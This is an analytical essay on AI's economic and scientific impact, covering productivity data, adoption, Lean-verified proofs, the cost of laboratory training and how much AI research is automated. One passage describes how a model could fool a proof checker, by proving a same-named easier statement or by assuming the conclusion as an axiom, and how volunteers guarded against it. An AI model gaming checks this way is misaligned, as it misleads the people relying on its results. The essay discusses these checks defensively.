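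In the third quarter, output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020, but quarterly figures vary too much for one to mean much by itself. The yearly figure is much closer to the 2% at which Jones and Tonetti's slow case starts than to the 4.2% of their fast case, although their figures measure income per person rather than output per hour.

AI cannot have caused all of the improvement since 2019, because the period begins three years before ChatGPT came out. Even if it had, we could not tell from the figures how much work AI covers. Growing at 2.3% a year instead of 1.5% for nearly seven years leaves output per hour about 5.4% higher. By the formula with σ = 0.5, that could mean AI made 4% of work ten times as productive, 14% of work one and a half times as productive, or 25% of work one and a quarter times as productive.

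Firms seem to be keeping more of what they produce. Workers received 52.7% of output as pay and benefits in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Output per hour rose faster than hourly pay that quarter, so labour cost per unit of output fell at an annual rate of 2.0%, but it rose by 1.8% over the whole year.

Farboodi and colleagues' model predicts a falling labour share, but the fall started too early to be good evidence for the model. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the share of US business income going to capital rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, when few firms had done much with generative AI. That share includes rent, interest and the replacement of worn-out equipment as well as profits. These are also national totals, so they do not show whether the firms that use AI most have become more profitable than the rest.

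### Slow adoption or missing coverage?

If AI has had only a small effect on productivity so far, the reason may be that firms are slow to use it or that it doesn't cover enough of their work. Suppose AI could do 30% of an economy's work at ten times the speed, but people use it for only a fifth of that work. The formula then uses *s* = 6%, and with σ = 0.5 output rises by about 9%. Output would rise by the same amount if AI could do only 6% of the work and people used it for all of that. But the first economy needs training and reorganisation, while the second needs better models or more data.

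Surveys of AI use can't separate slow adoption from missing coverage, because each can cause the other. A firm may not use AI because it handles two steps of a process well but fails at the third, which would look like slow adoption in a survey. Firms that don't use AI on a task may also never record the data that would improve AI at that task, so slow adoption can lead to missing coverage later.

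Peyman Shahidi, one of Demirer's co-authors, told MIT Sloan that the costs of adopting AI outweigh the gains until a firm reaches a certain threshold. Before then, a firm that is reorganising successfully can look less productive than one that has done nothing.

The best chance to distinguish missing coverage from slow adoption would come when a new model suddenly covers a step that earlier models could not do. If missing coverage was the obstacle, use should jump within months in occupations where AI already handled the neighbouring steps, and much less elsewhere. If slow adoption was, use should keep rising gradually in both groups of occupations. The large improvement in freelance design work between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 is a possible test case. Researchers could compare design studios that already used AI for briefs and drafts with similar studios that did not, and follow both over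 time.

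## How does uneven coverage limit scientific research?

Jones and Tonetti's fast-growth case depends on automation speeding up research, and research consists of very different tasks. A researcher chooses a question, designs a way to answer it, does the work, checks the result and decides what to try next. How much of these tasks AI can take over varies by field, largely because results are far easier to check in some fields than in others.

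### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. Its kernel, a small checking program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from results it has already accepted. Suppose a model has to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. It might start by writing the numbers as 2*a* and 2*b*. Lean then displays the remaining goal, which is to show that 2*a* + 2*b* is twice some whole number. The model supplies *a* + *b*, and the proof is complete. If it supplies *a* + 2*b*, Lean reports an error.

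This makes Lean an excellent grader for RL. A complete proof scores 1 and anything else scores 0, however persuasive it sounds, and the model can try again any number of times. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof (Hubert et al., *Nature*, 2025) learned this way from millions of problems that software had translated from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. A bad translation does little harm because it usually still gives the model a statement to prove or disprove. For the hardest problems, where all its attempts might fail, AlphaProof generated many variations, some of them easier, and trained on those. It solved three of the five non-geometry problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, but needed days of computing.

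Two years later, AI was proving famous conjectures. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) gives its size as 175,187 Lean files and about 17 million lines. Nobody could read all of that, but *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independently written checker checked it in under 28 minutes. Three days after Alpöge's release, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of a matrix grows faster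 than any polynomial in the matrix's size. Both have Lean versions.

A checker is also useful for testing finished work, but only if people rule out ways of fooling it. A model could prove an easier statement with the same name, or add the conclusion as an axiom. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers dealt with these risks within a day. They used two independent tools to confirm that the theorem exactly matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had already vetted its wording. Several checkers then accepted an exported copy of the proof, which the volunteers used so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Rubinstein's own check showed that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

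Ordinary written proofs are much more prone to error than complete Lean proofs. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated mathematical results on 6 October, many with formal versions. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which a complete Lean proof could not have contained, and revised 14 others.

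### What a proof checker leaves out

Lean checks whether a proof establishes a statement, not whether the statement means what its author intended. If a faulty definition of "prime" excluded every number, any claim about all primes would be true, and Lean would accept a proof of it. The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because experts had agreed on its formal wording in advance. An AI system that invents a new theory also invents the definitions, so someone has to read them to check that they mean what was intended.

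A correct proof may also leave mathematicians with little idea of why the theorem is true. Within two days of the announcement, Rubinstein had used three AI systems to help write a 265-page guide to the argument. That draft reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims without fully proving any of them. A much shorter Lean proof followed on 25 November, though it still has tens of thousands of lines. Other mathematicians need the ideas in a form they can use on other problems, and a score of 1 for a correct proof does not reward a model for providing that.

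The kernel also cannot measure a theorem's importance. It would give the same score to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as to a proof that 4,817 + 2,996 = 7,813. Bernhard Riemann posed the question, and generations of mathematicians showed that the answer mattered. A developer could try to automate that judgement by rewarding theorems that shorten the proofs of other theorems, which a program can measure. But this would favour results useful in existing mathematics, and might give a low score to a question that opens a new field.

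### When each attempt is an experiment

Checking whether an answer is right can be expensive in laboratory science. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Dylan Patel (2026) put the cost of a single biological experiment at hundreds to thousands of dollars. Each takes hours, and many take days. At $500 per experiment, 64 attempts at one training task would cost $32,000, compared with the $480 of computing that Erdil and colleagues estimated for 64 attempts at a software task. Ten thousand such laboratory tasks would cost $320 million.

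Each round of training depends on the results of the one before, so adding robots can't remove the delay. If an experiment takes two days, 60 rounds take four months, even if all the attempts in a round run at once. Results also vary by chance, so a good plan can get a bad score. Running each experiment four times halves the random error but quadruples the cost.

Researchers have tried several ways to train models with fewer new experiments, and the cheapest is to reuse old results. The research organisation FutureHouse trained ether0, a 24-billion-weight model, with RL on 640,730 chemistry problems across 375 types of task. Its paper, *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), reports that ether0 did better than leading general models and human experts at designing molecules. A program can grade the model's answer to a question about a reaction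 by comparing it with the product that chemists recorded. This works only where chemists have already made the measurements, and Kourabi and Patel point out that published results often contradict each other even on basic questions.

Simulations can fill some of the gaps. In *rbio1* (2025), Istrate and colleagues trained a language model to predict whether suppressing one gene would change the activity of another. They used existing models of cell biology to score its answers, so the training needed no additional laboratory data. The trained model was among the best on PerturbQA, a test built from real gene-suppression experiments. But the training rewards agreement with another model, so if that model is wrong about a cell, the language model learns the same mistake, which only an experiment would reveal.

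Kourabi and Patel describe a plan at Periodic Labs, a start-up, to combine simulation with physical experiments. The company's model would test ideas in increasingly accurate simulators and send the most promising ones to a physical laboratory. The laboratory results would provide the reward for training the model. The company would also know exactly what went into each experiment, which published papers often leave unclear. Kourabi and Patel report no results from this design.

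Another option is to train models to write research plans without carrying the plans out. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), Goel and colleagues used software to extract research goals and matching rubrics from published papers. The model wrote a plan for each goal, and a fixed copy of the original model scored it against the rubric. Experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original's for 70% of a set of machine-learning goals. For goals from medical papers and recent preprints, training raised AI judges' scores by a relative 12–22%. Nobody ran the studies, so these results provide little evidence about whether higher-rated plans lead to more discoveries.

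Models can also use laboratory results without being trained on them. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory to find cheaper ways to make proteins outside living cells. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. GPT-5 received each round's results as text, and its weights did not change. The laboratory could test thousands of mixtures at once, but the model had only six chances to learn from the results and try something new.

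Long experiments also give a model little feedback, since it may act for days before receiving one score. Kourabi and Patel suggest using a rubric to score intermediate steps, such as choosing the right control. This provides more feedback, but an unusual method that works may lose marks because it looks wrong.

### AI research is a case in between

AI researchers do their experiments on computers, so a model can write the code, run it and read the result. Small experiments are cheap and quick to repeat, but large training runs are expensive and slow. No program can reliably check whether a research question was worth asking.

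AI models perform best where people have set a fixed goal. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which Claude has to speed up code that trains a small model without changing what the code does. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

Anthropic also gave a group of agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap the agents closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and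 the method did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

Models' judgement also seems to be improving. Anthropic found 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how each session had ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for Anthropic's best model in November 2025 and 64% for its best in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the human choice was poor, this doesn't mean that models choose better than researchers in general, and the increase is more informative than either percentage.

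Coverage is uneven in everyday research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents, working without human help, completed 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise may not come only from better models.

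Success also ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Engineers can test and time serving code, so ease of checking can't fully explain the gap. Serving code may depend more on OpenAI's own hardware and systems, which would make the lower success rate a case of missing training data, or the tasks may be longer.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real research because their builders choose tasks that a program can judge. He compares the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time inside companies with the length forecast for similar models from METR's benchmark. The forecast length is 33 times the observed length for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. Part of this gap may come from the comparison, since Naam inferred the benchmark figures from a general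 capability index and researchers sometimes give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible. But a gap this large is consistent with what Epoch AI found when it gave models its own staff's work.

### The pace of an invented project

Consider two invented research projects, one on AI and one in a biology laboratory. They are identical except for the time their experiments take. Suppose that AI makes the preparation and analysis ten times as fast and leaves everything else unchanged:

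| Step | AI project, before | After | Biology project, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question and design | 30 hours | 30 | 30 hours | 30 |
| Preparing the experiments | 60 | 6 | 60 | 6 |
| Running the experiments | 40 | 40 | 400 | 400 |
| Analysing the data | 50 | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| Checking and deciding what to do next | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 200 | 101 | 560 | 461 |

By Amdahl's law, the formula from the discussion of growth, the AI project becomes 2.0 times as fast and the biology project 1.2 times. Even if preparation and analysis took no time, the speedups would be only 2.2 and 1.2. The AI project would then gain most from faster experiments or better judgement, while experiments would take up almost all of the biology project's remaining time.

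OpenAI's 46% is a success rate, which counts tasks regardless of their length, so it can't be used in this formula as the covered share of the work. If an agent completes eight of ten half-hour tasks and one of four eight-hour tasks, it succeeds 64% of the time but does only 12 of the 37 hours of work, or 32%. The rate also leaves out work that researchers never delegate, such as deciding which project to pursue.

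Failed attempts also take time. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the researcher does the task from scratch whenever the agent fails. At a success rate of 46%, the expected time is 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.1 hours, a saving of 29%. If such tasks make up 40% of the researcher's week, the agent saves about 12% of the week. The saving could be larger, because a failed attempt may still contain useful work.

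Anthropic's index comes closer to a share of working time. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude rate how much of each one AI does. The index weights tasks by the human working time they involve. In August 2026, AI led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, but did none of it without human supervision. To count as leading a task, Claude has to complete most of it from a broad instruction. The 26% is therefore not the share of time saved, and it depends on Claude's assessment of its own role.

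### Are the uncovered steps already setting the pace?

Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint, which Anthropic describes as an example of Amdahl's law. An automated reviewer helps, but Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website.

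OpenAI's report contains a similar pattern. Grendel1209 (2026), a forum user, points out in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that the number of experiments per researcher has nearly levelled off, while the amount of code and the use of AI have risen sharply. Experiments need computing power, which better coding agents do not supply. A survey in the report supports this explanation. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff to keep their coding agents, but only 30% of its computing power. Researchers may also be running larger or better-chosen experiments, in which case counting experiments understates progress.

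The evidence on overall progress is more favourable to AI. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses METR's finding that no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns had yet appeared that would prevent further acceleration.

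These findings are compatible. If coding took 54% of the time needed for progress and became eight times as fast, Amdahl's law would give an overall speedup of 1.9 times. Progress could then double even though review and computing power were already holding it back, and it could keep accelerating if AI took over the next slowest step. The Rundown AI reports that the OpenAI researchers interviewed credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's coding agent helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. They still complained about the agents' research judgement.

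### Can fast fields speed up slow ones?

AI could accelerate all of science without being good at every step. Better analysis can get more from each experiment, and better simulation can make some experiments unnecessary. In the biology project above, avoiding half of the experiments would cut the total from 461 hours to 261, a much larger saving than making preparation and analysis instantaneous. OpenAI's *AI as a scientific collaborator* (2026) argues that this kind of help is already arriving, with researchers using the company's models to interpret complex data and move more quickly from one experiment to the next. OpenAI has an interest in making this claim because it supplies those models.

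AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the best precedent for computing speeding up biology. It can often predict in minutes a structure that could take months or years to determine in a laboratory. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures in a public database that laboratories had spent half a century filling. Few other parts of biology have a comparable collection, so researchers would first have to run experiments to produce the training data for a similar system.

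Better instruments could produce that data faster. Medra, a start-up that Kourabi and Patel describe, plans a laboratory with hundreds of robots to generate biological data for AI developers. AI systems that write control software or operate robots well would make such laboratories cheaper to build. But engineers have worked on laboratory automation for decades, and Kourabi and Patel are cautious about the timetable. They expect improvements to come from limiting what each laboratory has to do, not from a sudden breakthrough.

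Experiments are most likely to remain the limit where nobody knows the rules well enough to simulate the results. Engineers can test an aircraft wing on a computer because they know the equations for air flow. No one has equations that predict how a new drug will affect a whole person, and a faster computer does not supply them. AI may also produce promising drug candidates faster than laboratories can test them. Fewer of the chosen drugs will fail if they are the best of 10,000 candidates instead of the best of 100, but each one still has to go through the same trials.

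How much a field gains therefore depends on what its experiments are for. A chemist looking for a better catalyst may run hundreds of trials that fail, and a good model could predict many of those failures. By contrast, in a five-year trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks, AI could help design the study, recruit patients and, in an afternoon, analyse the results. It could perhaps also find an early sign in the blood that reliably predicts heart attacks, but to show that the sign is reliable, researchers would have to follow patients for long enough to see who had a heart attack.
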